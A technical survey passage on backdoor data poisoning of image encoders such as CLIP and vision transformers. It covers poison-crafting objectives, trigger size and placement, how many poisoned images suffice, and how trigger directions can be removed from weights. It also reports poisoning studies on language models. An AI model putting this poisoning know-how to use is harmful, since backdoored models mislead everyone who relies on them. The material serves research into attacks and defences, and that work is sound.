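A frozen encoder can also block the attack almost completely. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, which uses no labels. They then froze it and trained the classification layers on all the images, using the poisoned labels. The poisoning rate was 5%, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues.

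| Attack | ASR, whole network trained with labels | ASR, frozen SimCLR encoder | CA, whole network | CA, frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.20% | 94.92% | 82.25% |
| Blended | 98.25% | 12.19% | 94.14% | 81.85% |
| WaNet | 98.64% | 9.48% | 94.29% | 80.29% |
| Clean-label | 99.19% | 5.87% | 94.82% | 82.08% |

Part of the remaining ASR is ordinary classification error. A classifier that gets 18% of images wrong, with its mistakes spread evenly over the nine other classes, would put 2% of non-target images in the target class even without a backdoor.

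Huang and colleagues attribute this result to SimCLR's strong augmentations. SimCLR trains the encoder to give similar features to heavily altered copies of the same image, and the alterations damage the trigger. In a plot of the features, triggered images were close to clean images of their true class, so $d$ was small.

Other frozen encoders may still be vulnerable. The BadNets trigger in this experiment was only 2 × 2 pixels, and the encoder was trained on a small dataset. With a larger patch on ImageNet images, Subramanya and colleagues reached an average ASR of 69.6% across ten source-target pairs against linear heads trained on a frozen ViT-Base. CLIP may also keep more of a trigger than SimCLR does, because Radford and colleagues trained it with random cropping as the only augmentation.

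The closest evidence for CLIP comes from prompt tuning. The backdoored models in *CLIP-Inspector* had an average attack success rate of 84.4%, so their frozen features evidently contained enough information about the triggers for the attacks to work. This may not carry over to a linear head, because CoCoOp's extra network can learn rules that a linear head can't, and one of the attacks used an optimised trigger.

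Published linear probes of CLIP do not necessarily test poisoning of the head's training data. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, reported an ASR of 89.81% for a linear head on a CLIP encoder, but they had poisoned the encoder's pretraining data and trained the head on clean images.

An attacker who can choose any trigger would pick something the encoder already represents strongly. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* uses concepts such as "airplane" this way and reports an attack success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10. However, it trained the last nine layers of the encoder along with the head, so this result doesn't show how well such a trigger works when the whole encoder is frozen.

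### Feature collision

A frozen encoder helps the attacker because its features are predictable. The attacker can download the same encoder, compute the feature vector of any image, and design poisoned images around that vector.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to attack a single chosen image without any trigger. They took an ordinary image $b$ from the target class and altered it until its features nearly matched those of the victim image $v$, the one they wanted the classifier to get wrong:

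$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert z(x) - z(v)\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the picture's features towards the victim's. The second keeps the picture close to $b$, so a person would still give it the correct label. The result is a feature collision, in which two images look different to a person but have almost the same features.

The encoder was a frozen InceptionV3, a CNN, and the task was to tell dogs from fish. One poisoned image among 1,801 training images made the head misclassify the target image in all 1,099 trials, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The poisoned image rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

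Shafahi and colleagues point out that this perfect score depended on the head having more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training images, which let it fit every image, including the poison. A ten-class head on ViT-Base has 7,680 weights, so it would not be guaranteed to fit 50,000 images.

Training every layer of a small AlexNet made the attack much harder. Training adjusted the early filters until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. Reaching a success rate of about 60% took 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the victim image blended in.

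*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* turned feature collision into a backdoor. In this paper, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) replaced the single victim with images that carry a trigger. Let $s$ be an image from the source class, which the attacker wants misclassified, and $b$ an image from the target class. The poisoned image is

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert z(x) - z(T(s))\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - b\rVert_\infty < \epsilon .$$

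The constraint limits how much any pixel value can change, and the experiments used $\epsilon = 16$ on a scale from 0 to 255. The poisoned image looks like $b$, has the correct label and doesn't visibly contain the trigger, so the attacker can keep the trigger secret until test time.

One such image would train the head for only one source image with the trigger in one place, so Saha and colleagues optimised a batch of poisons together. At each step they drew new source images, pasted the trigger at random positions, matched each poison to a nearby triggered image in feature space, and moved the poison's features closer to that image's.

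This suits a frozen encoder because the head receives only feature vectors. If the collision is exact, a correctly labelled poison has the same effect on the head as a triggered source image with a false label. Their results support this. They trained the last layer of AlexNet on pairs of ImageNet classes, with 800 clean images per class, and compared their poisons with ordinary BadNets poisons. The table shows the percentage of triggered source images that the head assigned to the target class.

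| Poisoned images | BadNets (visible trigger, false labels) | Hidden trigger (correct labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

With 100 poisons, hiding the trigger cost the attacker almost nothing. Clean accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% for an unpoisoned head.

With 100 poisons, the ASR rose from 37.0% for a trigger patch 15 pixels wide to 56.3% for 30 pixels and 88.2% for 60 pixels. This fits the shift condition, although a 60-pixel patch can also cover part of the object.

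Training more layers weakened the attack here too. In a version that matched features from an earlier layer, the ASR was 49.6% when only the last layer was trained and 35.4% when the last three were.

The attack was also much weaker when the trigger had to work on images from any class. With 20 classes and 400 poisons, it succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images from a single source class, but on only 30.7% of those from all the other classes. A few hundred poisons can surround the triggered images of one class in feature space, but can't easily cover those of 19 classes, because each class starts from a different place in that space.

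The attacker also needs to know the encoder. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) notes that two images with similar features in one encoder may be far apart in another. Huang and colleagues saw a related effect when they optimised a trigger against one SimCLR encoder. Their full defence, which trains a new encoder, reduced the ASR from 99.70% to 1.02%. Freezing a public CLIP or DINO encoder doesn't give this protection, because the attacker can download the same weights.

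Not all clean-label attacks need this preparation. *Checkerboard* (2026) computes its trigger from a fixed formula, without training a substitute model or looking at the data, and outperformed earlier clean-label attacks with similarly small pixel changes. If the encoder is frozen, though, the trigger still has to shift the features in a way the linear head can use.

### Can one poisoned image be enough?

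In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved that a single poisoned point can put a backdoor into a linear classifier, even if the attacker can't see the training data. The backdoor affects every input that carries the trigger, whereas the single poison of Shafahi and colleagues affected one chosen image.

The theorem concerns a classifier $f$ without a bias, which answers $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $f \cdot x$. Training minimises

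$$\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - y_i\, f\cdot x_i).$$

A training point adds to the loss until its score is on the correct side by at least 1. The attacker picks a random direction $u$ of length one and adds the point $x_p = r u$ with the label $+1$. The theorem guarantees a backdoor, with high probability, if

$$r > \tfrac12\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right).$$

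- $r$ is the length of the poisoned point.
- $n$ is the number of clean training points.
- $R$ is the greatest length of any clean point.
- $\tau$ is an upper limit on how closely any clean point aligns with $u$, measured as the absolute cosine of the angle between them.
- $C$ is the weight on the data in the loss, so a larger $C$ means weaker regularisation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose training has finished but $f \cdot x_p$ is still below 1. The poison then pulls $f$ in its own direction with strength $Cr^2$. The clean points oppose this pull with strength at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the regularisation opposes it with strength less than 1. If $Cr^2 > Cn\tau Rr + 1$, the loss can still fall, which contradicts the assumption that training has finished. Solving this inequality for $r$ gives the bound.

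At test time the attacker adds $Bx_p$ to an input, where $B$ is the largest absolute value of the classifier's score. Since $f \cdot x_p$ is at least 1, this raises the score by at least $B$, so even the most negative score becomes at least zero.

If the clean data has no component along the direction $u$, then $\tau = 0$ and the bound shrinks to $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. Peinemann and colleagues show that the poisoned classifier then behaves on clean data exactly as an unpoisoned one would. The two-dimensional example is such a case, since no clean image there has a component along the trigger.

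Frozen CLIP features are a much harder case. Take $n = 50{,}000$ images with 768-dimensional features scaled to length one, so $R = 1$. The cosine between a random direction and a feature vector is typically about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, but the largest of 50,000 such values is likely to be around 0.17, so 0.2 is a reasonable value for $\tau$. With $C = 1$, the bound is

$$r > \tfrac12\left(10{,}000 + \sqrt{10{,}000^2 + 4}\right) \approx 10{,}000 .$$

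A normalised feature vector has length one, but the poison would have to be 10,000 times that length. Leaving the features unnormalised doesn't help, because the bound grows in proportion to $R$. A poison of length one satisfies the bound only if $\tau$ is below 0.00002, which requires a direction that the clean images hardly use.

The bound is a very cautious sufficient condition, because it assumes that every clean image counteracts the poison as strongly as $\tau$ allows. If the clean images' effects instead pointed in random directions with a typical cosine of 0.036, their combined effect would be about $\sqrt{50{,}000} \times 0.036 \approx 8$ rather than 10,000. Even by this rough estimate, a single poison of length one would be too weak.

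Peinemann and colleagues also needed far less than the bound in their experiments, where one poisoned point gave perfect attack success. On Spambase, a set of word counts from emails, both the poison and the change at test time were no longer than the longest clean data point. On CIFAR-10, with the classes merged into vehicles and animals, the poison was no longer than the longest clean image vector, but the change at test time was about four times as long, which is far stronger than a small sticker or a faint overlay.

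All of these experiments used raw pixels or tabular data rather than features from a pretrained encoder. An attacker can add any chosen vector directly to raw inputs, but with a frozen encoder they can edit only the pixels and must find an edit that moves the features of many different images in the same direction. Normalising the features limits the attacker further, because two unit vectors are at most 2 apart.

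## How many poisoned images are needed

Published attacks on image encoders use from a few dozen to several thousand poisoned images, although a single poisoned point can be enough for a linear classifier. Papers on these attacks often report only the poisoning rate.

The table includes experiments from *C^2 Attack* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025), which developed the concept-confusion attack described earlier, and *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which optimised a trigger that looks like a QR code. It also includes an experiment from *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), which attacked a CLIP model trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of three million captioned images from the web.

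| Study | Encoder | Data | What the training changed | Rate | Poisoned images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10 | encoder and head | 10% | 5,000 | 97.0% (patch), 100% (blended) |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | ImageNet sample | image encoder | 3% | 1,350 | 93.6–99.9% |
| Karayalçin and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | whole network | 1%, 5%, 10% | 500 to 10,000 | only 40–70% for some 1% models |
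| Hu and colleagues | CLIP ViTs | CIFAR-10 | last encoder layers and head | 1% | 500 | 100% |
| Liang and colleagues | CLIP and similar models | captioned images | whole model | 0.3% | – | 99.99% |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 500,000 captioned images | both encoders | 0.3% | 1,500 | 84.5–99.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues (Narcissus, correct labels) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-10 | encoder and head | 0.05% | 25 | 61.4% |
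| Subramanya and colleagues | ViT-Base | ImageNet | head only | 0.05% | 600 | 69.6% |
| *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* | CLIP ResNet-50 | Conceptual Captions | pretraining | 0.05% | 1,500 | 99.94% |
| *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* | CLIP ResNet-50 | Conceptual Captions | pretraining | 0.01% | 300 | about 50% |

A rate of 0.05% appears three times, and it stands for 25, 600 and 1,500 images.

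Karayalçin and colleagues studied ready-made backdoored models from *BackdoorBench* and chose poisoning rates of 1% and above because lower rates generally failed. They report an average attack success rate of 97.7%, but they excluded every model below 90%, so the average doesn't measure how often these attacks work. They also dropped one attack, a low-frequency pattern, because its success rate stayed below 5% in every available ViT.

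The 100% that Hu and colleagues report is hard to compare with the other results because their target class was "airplane" and one of their triggers was the concept "airplane". Many of the images relabelled for that trigger were probably already airplanes.

### The share of the target class

The overall rate hides the number of classes. Suppose a dataset has $N$ images in $K$ equally large classes, and the attacker takes $\rho N$ images from the other classes and relabels them all as one target class. The target class has $N/K$ genuine images, so the number of poisoned images per genuine one is

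$$\frac{\rho N}{N/K} = \rho K .$$

| Dataset | Classes | Rate | Poisoned images | Genuine target images | Poisoned share of the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1% | 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3% | about 38,000 | about 1,300 | 97% |
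| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.05% | 600 | about 1,300 | 32% |

Poisoning 1% of CIFAR-100 gives the target class the same mix of poisoned and clean images as poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-100's classes are a tenth the size. On the full ImageNet, a 3% rate would require inserting about 38,000 images. Even 0.05% would add almost half as many images as the target class already has.

The calculation assumes a single target class. An attacker who spreads the poisoned images over many targets produces a much smaller excess in each.

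An attacker can also avoid the excess by replacing images instead of adding them. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) replaced genuine images in the target class with poisoned ones, so every class kept its original size. It defined the "poison-rate" as the share of that class replaced, and used a separate term for the share of the whole dataset. With replacement, the overall rate can't exceed $1/K$, which is 0.1% on ImageNet. The same limit applies to clean-label attacks that alter existing images, since every poisoned image must already belong to the target class. Poisoning 3% of ImageNet with one target class therefore requires false labels or added images.

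The share of the target class that is poisoned shows how conspicuous an attack is, but it doesn't predict the ASR. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), 50 carefully chosen images (0.1% of the dataset and about 1% of the target class) with a BadNets patch gave an ASR of 91.8% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

### Why captioned web data needs so little poison

The best-known low figure comes from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP from scratch on Conceptual Captions for 30 epochs. They put a 16 × 16 checkerboard patch on a few images and paired these with captions that mentioned the target class. With 300 such images, or 0.01% of the data, the ASR was about 50% when they classified images by text prompt. Accuracy on clean images did not drop significantly. (Their lowest rate appears in the text as 0.0005%, but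 the 150 images in the matching plot are 0.005% of three million.)

An even smaller figure from the same work, 0.0001%, is for a different attack that uses no trigger. Three poisoned pairs made the model misclassify one particular image 40% of the time.

Carlini and Terzis compare their 0.01% poisoning rate with earlier supervised attacks that needed about 1% on average. Those earlier attacks were clean-label, whereas Carlini and Terzis pair images with captions about something else, which is much closer to a dirty-label attack. Some of the hundredfold difference must therefore come from the false captions and not from contrastive training.

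Mismatched captions are hard to spot because nobody reviews millions of web captions by hand, and many genuine ones describe their image badly. The attacker can also choose almost any concept as the target, including one that is rare in the data. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a corpus of about one million captions, more than half of the ImageNet classes had too few suitable captions to supply even 30 poisoned texts. If Conceptual Captions is similar, a typical class has fewer than about 90 genuine captions among three million, so 300 poisoned pairs, only 0.01% of the dataset, would outnumber them by more than three to one.

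Captions make the attack harder in one respect. Training can reduce the loss on a poisoned pair by moving the image's vector towards the caption's or the caption's vector towards the image's, but only the first puts the backdoor into the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis dealt with this by using many different captions for the same target, since changing how the model represents one trigger is easier than changing how it represents every caption. The attacker also has no direct control over the final label, which depends on how a later classifier maps the shifted vector. The text-prompt classifier was sometimes vulnerable when a linear head on the same encoder was not.

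Contrastive training without captions looks much less vulnerable. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained encoders on the images alone. One attack, SSL-Backdoor, reached an ASR between 13% and 39%, depending on the training method. Two others, PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder, stayed around 10%, the chance level for ten classes. A fourth, BLTO, did much better and kept a fairly high ASR on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without captions, an attacker cannot name the target and can work only through the images. This suggests that captions are a major reason very low poisoning rates can work, although the datasets and encoders differ too much for a direct comparison.

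Later work on CLIP has mostly used more poison than Carlini and Terzis did, usually 1,500 pairs out of 500,000, or 0.3%. *Neural Antidote* (2025) adopted this rate to match earlier studies, and Abdelraheem and colleagues also used it. These experiments show that 0.3% is enough, but none of them looked for the minimum.

An attacker would also have to get that many pairs into a real dataset. Yao and colleagues assume that someone can post between one and 10,000 poisoned samples online, with no guarantee that a dataset's builders will collect them. They cite work by Carlini and others that found such poisoning practical and cheap. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give an estimate from the same line of work that an attacker could potentially alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27%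 of Dolma, a common training set for language models. That estimate is for text and can't be used as a rate for image collections.

### What an attacker can use instead of more images

A stronger trigger reduces the number of images needed. Carlini and Terzis tested patch sizes with only 75 poisoned images. A 2 × 2 patch failed, a 4 × 4 patch began to work, and a 16 × 16 patch worked significantly better. Patches larger than 16 × 16 brought no clear gain. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) also found a strong link between patch size and success, and concluded that attacks can be compared fairly only at the same patch size.

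The better placement for the patch depends on how many images are poisoned. Below about 300 images, Carlini and Terzis got better results by always placing the patch in the same corner. When they placed it randomly in 75 images, the model learned almost nothing about the patch. Above 300, random placement was far more effective, and the backdoor then worked wherever the patch appeared.

An attacker can also make up for a weak trigger by poisoning more images. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested image triggers on LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts pictures. Triggers that did poorly at a 1% poisoning rate all reached a high ASR at about 5%. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), patch, blended and ISSBA triggers all had an ASR of zero at 0.1% on a similar model. These models write text rather than choose a class, so their thresholds may not apply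 to classifiers.

Optimising the trigger can also substitute for poisoning more images. Liang and colleagues report that their optimised trigger beat the baselines by 11.4 percentage points at a 0.3% poisoning rate. They also chose to poison images that were already close to the target in feature space. In one of their two threat models, the attacker also controls the training, mainly so that the backdoor resists later fine-tuning. An ordinary data poisoner should therefore not expect to match their 99.99%. But in experiments by Abdelraheem and colleagues, a plain blended trigger did almost as well at the same rate, so optimisation could add little to it.

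Choosing the images carefully can help even when the trigger is a plain patch. In the ResNet-18 experiment with 50 images, the attacker preferred images near the boundary between classes, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 91.8%. Using 500 images raised it only to 98.4%.

Backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels are usually harder to carry out. Among these clean-label attacks on CLIP, Narcissus relied on an optimised pattern and SIG on many more poisoned images.

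How often a network sees poisoned images during training depends on the number of those images and the number of epochs, which the user sets. Multiplying the two gives 250 exposures for Narcissus on CLIP, 9,000 for the 300 images of Carlini and Terzis, and 15,000 for the 1,500 captioned images of Abdelraheem and colleagues. These totals ignore the learning rate and the kind of trigger, so they can't rank attacks, but a count of poisoned images is incomplete without the number of epochs. Some triggers also need longer training than others. When Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller transformers at a 10% poisoning rate, they trained for 5 epochs with a patch and 20 with WaNet's warp to get a high enough ASR.

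### A bound that scales with one over the rate

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how badly a backdoor can perform. It considers two classes, with class 0 as the target. The attacker poisons each training example with probability $\rho$, adding a fixed vector $\eta$ to it and labeling it 0. The example can be a raw image or a feature vector from a frozen encoder.

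If we measure error as the absolute difference between two probabilities, their upper bounds simplify to

$$R_{\text{backdoor}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{\rho}, \qquad R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{1-\rho} .$$

- $R_{\text{backdoor}}$ and $R_{\text{clean}}$ are the trained model's expected errors on triggered and on clean examples.
- $R_{\text{mix}}$ is its expected error on new data with the same proportion of poison as the training set, compared with the best possible predictor for that mixture.
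- $h$ is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length away from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The larger of the two classes' values counts.

The bounds also require a long enough trigger vector, unless it is roughly perpendicular to the line between the two class averages.

The factor $1/\rho$ comes from averaging. Poisoned examples make up a fraction $\rho$ of the mixture, so a model with a small average error could still have nearly all of that error on them. The term $h$ accounts for overlap between clean and triggered examples. If clean examples often lie as far along the trigger's direction as triggered ones do, even the best predictor will confuse the two.

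Suppose $R_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.1% and $h$ is 0.05%. The error on triggered examples is at most 1.5% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and at most 15% at a rate of 1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the limit is 150%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%.

The attack may still succeed when the upper bound guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues' lower bound on the backdoor's error has no factor of $1/\rho$, so they haven't proved that low poisoning rates must fail. An attacker can't use the upper bound to pick a number of images that is sure to work, because $R_{\text{mix}}$ depends on the training algorithm and the amount of data, and nobody knows its value for a fine-tuned ViT. The theory also assumes that the trigger adds the same vector to every example, whereas a pasted patch replaces the pixels beneath it.

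Their results for large datasets assume that the poisoning rate stays fixed as the dataset grows. If the clean data have a Gaussian spread in every direction, the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction works. A trigger in unused feature directions has the same advantage against a linear head.

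If the attacker adds a fixed number $m$ of poisoned images to a dataset of size $n$, the poisoning rate $\rho = m/n$ shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. If $R_{\text{mix}}$ falls in proportion to $n^{-\gamma}$, the first part of the bound becomes proportional to $n^{1-\gamma}/m$, which grows with the dataset whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. Wang and colleagues leave this case open, but conjecture that the answer depends on both the clean data and the learning algorithm.

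### Count or fraction

The number of poisoned images likely matters more than their fraction of the training set when the whole encoder trains for a fixed number of epochs. Each poisoned image then gets the same number of training steps, no matter how many clean images without the trigger are in the set.

Carlini and Terzis tested how a fixed number of poisoned images performs as the dataset grows, using CLIP with a ResNet-50. With 300 poisoned images, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed between a dataset of 50,000 images and one of three million, even though the poisoning rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned images, the backdoor stayed strong up to one million images but weakened at two and three million.

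Here they measured how much more similar the encoder's vectors for two images became when both carried the patch, averaged over eight models per setting. They used this instead of measuring the ASR directly, which would have required training far too many models. They argue that it predicts the ASR because images with similar vectors tend to get the same label.

Other evidence from image models is more limited. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* kept the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the dataset size, so larger datasets contained more poisoned images. It found no consistent trend across attacks, although they should have become stronger on larger datasets if only the number of poisoned images mattered. Poisoning with 1,500 captioned images works both in a dataset of three million pairs (0.05%) and in one of 500,000 (0.3%), which is consistent with the required number staying constant.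 However, the first case used a ResNet trained from scratch and the second a fine-tuned pretrained ViT, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The strongest evidence comes from language models. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

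Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution. To separate the two effects, Souly and colleagues trained the two smaller models on half and on double the normal amount of text, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned documents. They found the same in fine-tuning, where increasing the number of clean examples for an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the ASR.

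This doesn't always hold, even for language models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned pretraining data at rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, and after the later training stages the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts. The number of poisoned samples needed evidently depends on the behaviour being implanted and on the training that follows.

Nobody appears to have published such a test for a vision transformer, in pretraining or fine-tuning. The figure of 250 documents has no special meaning for images. Documents in the study by Souly and colleagues averaged about 1,700 tokens, and the models typically saw each one once, while an image encoder usually trains on each picture several times.

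For a linear head on a frozen encoder, the fraction of poisoned images may matter more than their number. The head's training loss is usually an average over all images plus a penalty on large weights. Adding clean images shrinks the poisoned images' share of the average but leaves the penalty unchanged. If training runs until the loss stops falling, the result depends on the fraction, not the number. In the two-dimensional example, the largest weight decay at which the backdoor can form depends on the poisoned fraction and the shift. If those are fixed, it is the same for a thousand images as for a million.

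## How a vision transformer represents a trigger

The feature shift $d$ in the analysis of linear heads is the difference between an encoder's final outputs with and without the trigger. A vision transformer builds its output over many layers, so making the same comparison at each layer shows where the trigger's effect is. In the bus example, the yellow square first affects a few patch tokens, and attention has to carry its effect to the CLS token.

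### One direction per layer

Karayalçin and colleagues traced this route in backdoored ViT-B/16 models. They took pairs of images that differ only in the trigger and averaged the difference between their activations. If $x^l$ is the activation vector of a clean image at layer $l$, and $x_t^l$ that of its triggered copy, the backdoor direction for $n$ pairs is

$$r^l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,\,x_t)} \left(x_t^l - x^l\right).$$

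The average keeps the part of the change that the images share. Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version from the CLS token alone, which gives 768 numbers, and another from all 197 tokens joined end to end, which gives 151,296. (These are directions among activations. Abdelraheem and colleagues work with directions among weights.)

A direction that separates triggered images from clean ones doesn't necessarily influence the classification. *LLM Forensics* (2026) makes this point about language models, where a feature can indicate a trigger without affecting the output. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore intervened in the network in three ways.

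They added $r^l$ to the activations of clean images at one layer and counted how many images the model then assigned to the target class. They also subtracted $r^l$ from the activations of triggered images and counted how many the model then assigned to their original class. Both are activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs.

The remaining test, weight orthogonalisation, changes the model permanently. With $\hat r$ as the chosen direction scaled to length one, each matrix $W$ that writes into the residual stream becomes

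$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W .$$

Multiplying the new matrix on the left by $\hat r^{\top}$ gives $\hat r^{\top}W - \hat r^{\top}W = 0$, because $\hat r^{\top}\hat r = 1$. Its output therefore has no component along $\hat r$, whatever the input. Karayalçin and colleagues edited the patch embedding and the output matrices of every attention step and every MLP (the small network applied to each token after attention), so that no layer could pass the trigger on along this direction.

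### The projection in two dimensions

Suppose the CLS token has only two numbers, and the head predicts "bus" when the first number is positive and "car" when it is negative. A typical car is at $(-1, 0)$ and a typical bus at $(1, 0)$. The trigger adds $r = (1.8, 2.4)$, which has length 3, so $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

Adding $r$ to the clean car gives $(0.8, 2.4)$, which the head calls a bus. Subtracting $r$ from the triggered car gives the clean car back. Removing the direction multiplies every vector by

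$$I - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Image | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean car | (−1, 0), car | (−0.64, 0.48), car |
| Triggered car | (0.8, 2.4), bus | (−0.64, 0.48), car |
| Typical bus | (1, 0), bus | (0.64, −0.48), bus |
| Unusual bus | (0.5, 1), bus | (−0.16, 0.12), car |

With the trigger direction removed, the clean and triggered cars coincide, so the trigger has no effect. But the model now classifies the unusual bus as a car. The backdoor works because the trigger direction includes some of the evidence for "bus", so removing that direction also removes this evidence from real buses.

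In a real network, later layers respond nonlinearly to the edited activations, and the trigger doesn't shift every image by exactly $r$.

### Results on 33 models

The averages cover the 33 *BackdoorBench* models with an ASR of at least 90%. Besides BadNets, the blended trigger and WaNet, the attacks include TrojanNN, which uses a fixed pattern in one part of the image, and BPP, which slightly reduces the image's colour detail. The other two attacks, SSBA and InputAware, are listed in the CLIP table above as ISSBA and IAD. For the steering tests, Karayalçin and colleagues used the layer in each model where the combined steering scores rose most over the previous layer.

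| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 | 13 | 8 | 33 |
| **Original model** | | | | |
| ASR | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% | 97.7% |
| CA | 95.4% | 78.6% | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| Triggered images classified correctly | 2.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| **Direction added to clean images** | | | | |
| Sent to target class, CLS token only | 59.3% | 62.1% | 89.0% | 67.6% |
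| Sent to target class, all tokens | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 93.7% |
| **Direction subtracted from triggered images** | | | | |
| Classified correctly, CLS token only | 22.8% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 21.3% |
| Classified correctly, all tokens | 70.6% | 39.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| **Direction removed from the weights** | | | | |
| ASR | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| CA | 93.9% | 78.0% | 70.4% | 82.0% |
| Triggered images classified correctly | 84.6% | 51.4% | 56.4% | 64.7% |

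Adding the direction to all tokens imitates the trigger almost perfectly. Subtracting it works less well, especially in the CLS token alone. One likely reason is that the patch tokens still contain the trigger, so later attention layers can copy it back into the CLS token. Karayalçin and colleagues also steered at only one layer and didn't tune the strength, so steering could probably achieve better scores.

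The strongest evidence that one direction carries the backdoor is that removing that direction from the weights cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Nearly all of the remaining 6.7% comes from CIFAR-100, where only the blended attack remained effective and the ASR of every other attack fell below 5%. The average on the other two datasets is 0.7%.

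Karayalçin and colleagues don't explain why the blended trigger kept working on CIFAR-100. The trigger may shift the activations along several directions on that dataset, in which case removing one would leave the others. The same kind of trigger stopped working on CIFAR-10, so blending alone can't explain the result.

### Why triggered images stay hard to classify

After the backdoor was removed, the models classified 82.0% of clean images correctly but only 64.7% of triggered ones. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of this gap to the trigger covering or distorting the object, which it still does when it no longer activates the backdoor.

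Their results for CIFAR-100 at a 5% poisoning rate point to further causes. The last column gives recall, evidently for the target class, meaning the share of real target-class images that the model recognises. (BadNets and WaNet had an ASR below 90% here, so the averages above leave these two models out.)

| Attack | ASR before → after | CA after | Triggered images correct after | Target-class recall before → after |
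|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.7% → 0.0% | 81.8% | 80.7% | 91% → 70% |
| WaNet | 75.8% → 0.0% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 75% → 14% |
| SSBA | 98.0% → 0.1% | 82.8% | 73.6% | 89% → 74% |
| BPP | 98.2% → 0.0% | 71.7% | 64.0% | 73% → 38% |
| TrojanNN | 99.7% → 0.0% | 81.6% | 55.7% | 90% → 0% |
| Blended | 99.5% → 53.9% | 81.9% | 22.8% | 92% → 81% |

A small BadNets patch hides little of the image, and accuracy on triggered images was within about one percentage point of clean accuracy. With the blended trigger, accuracy was low mostly because the backdoor still worked on more than half of the images.

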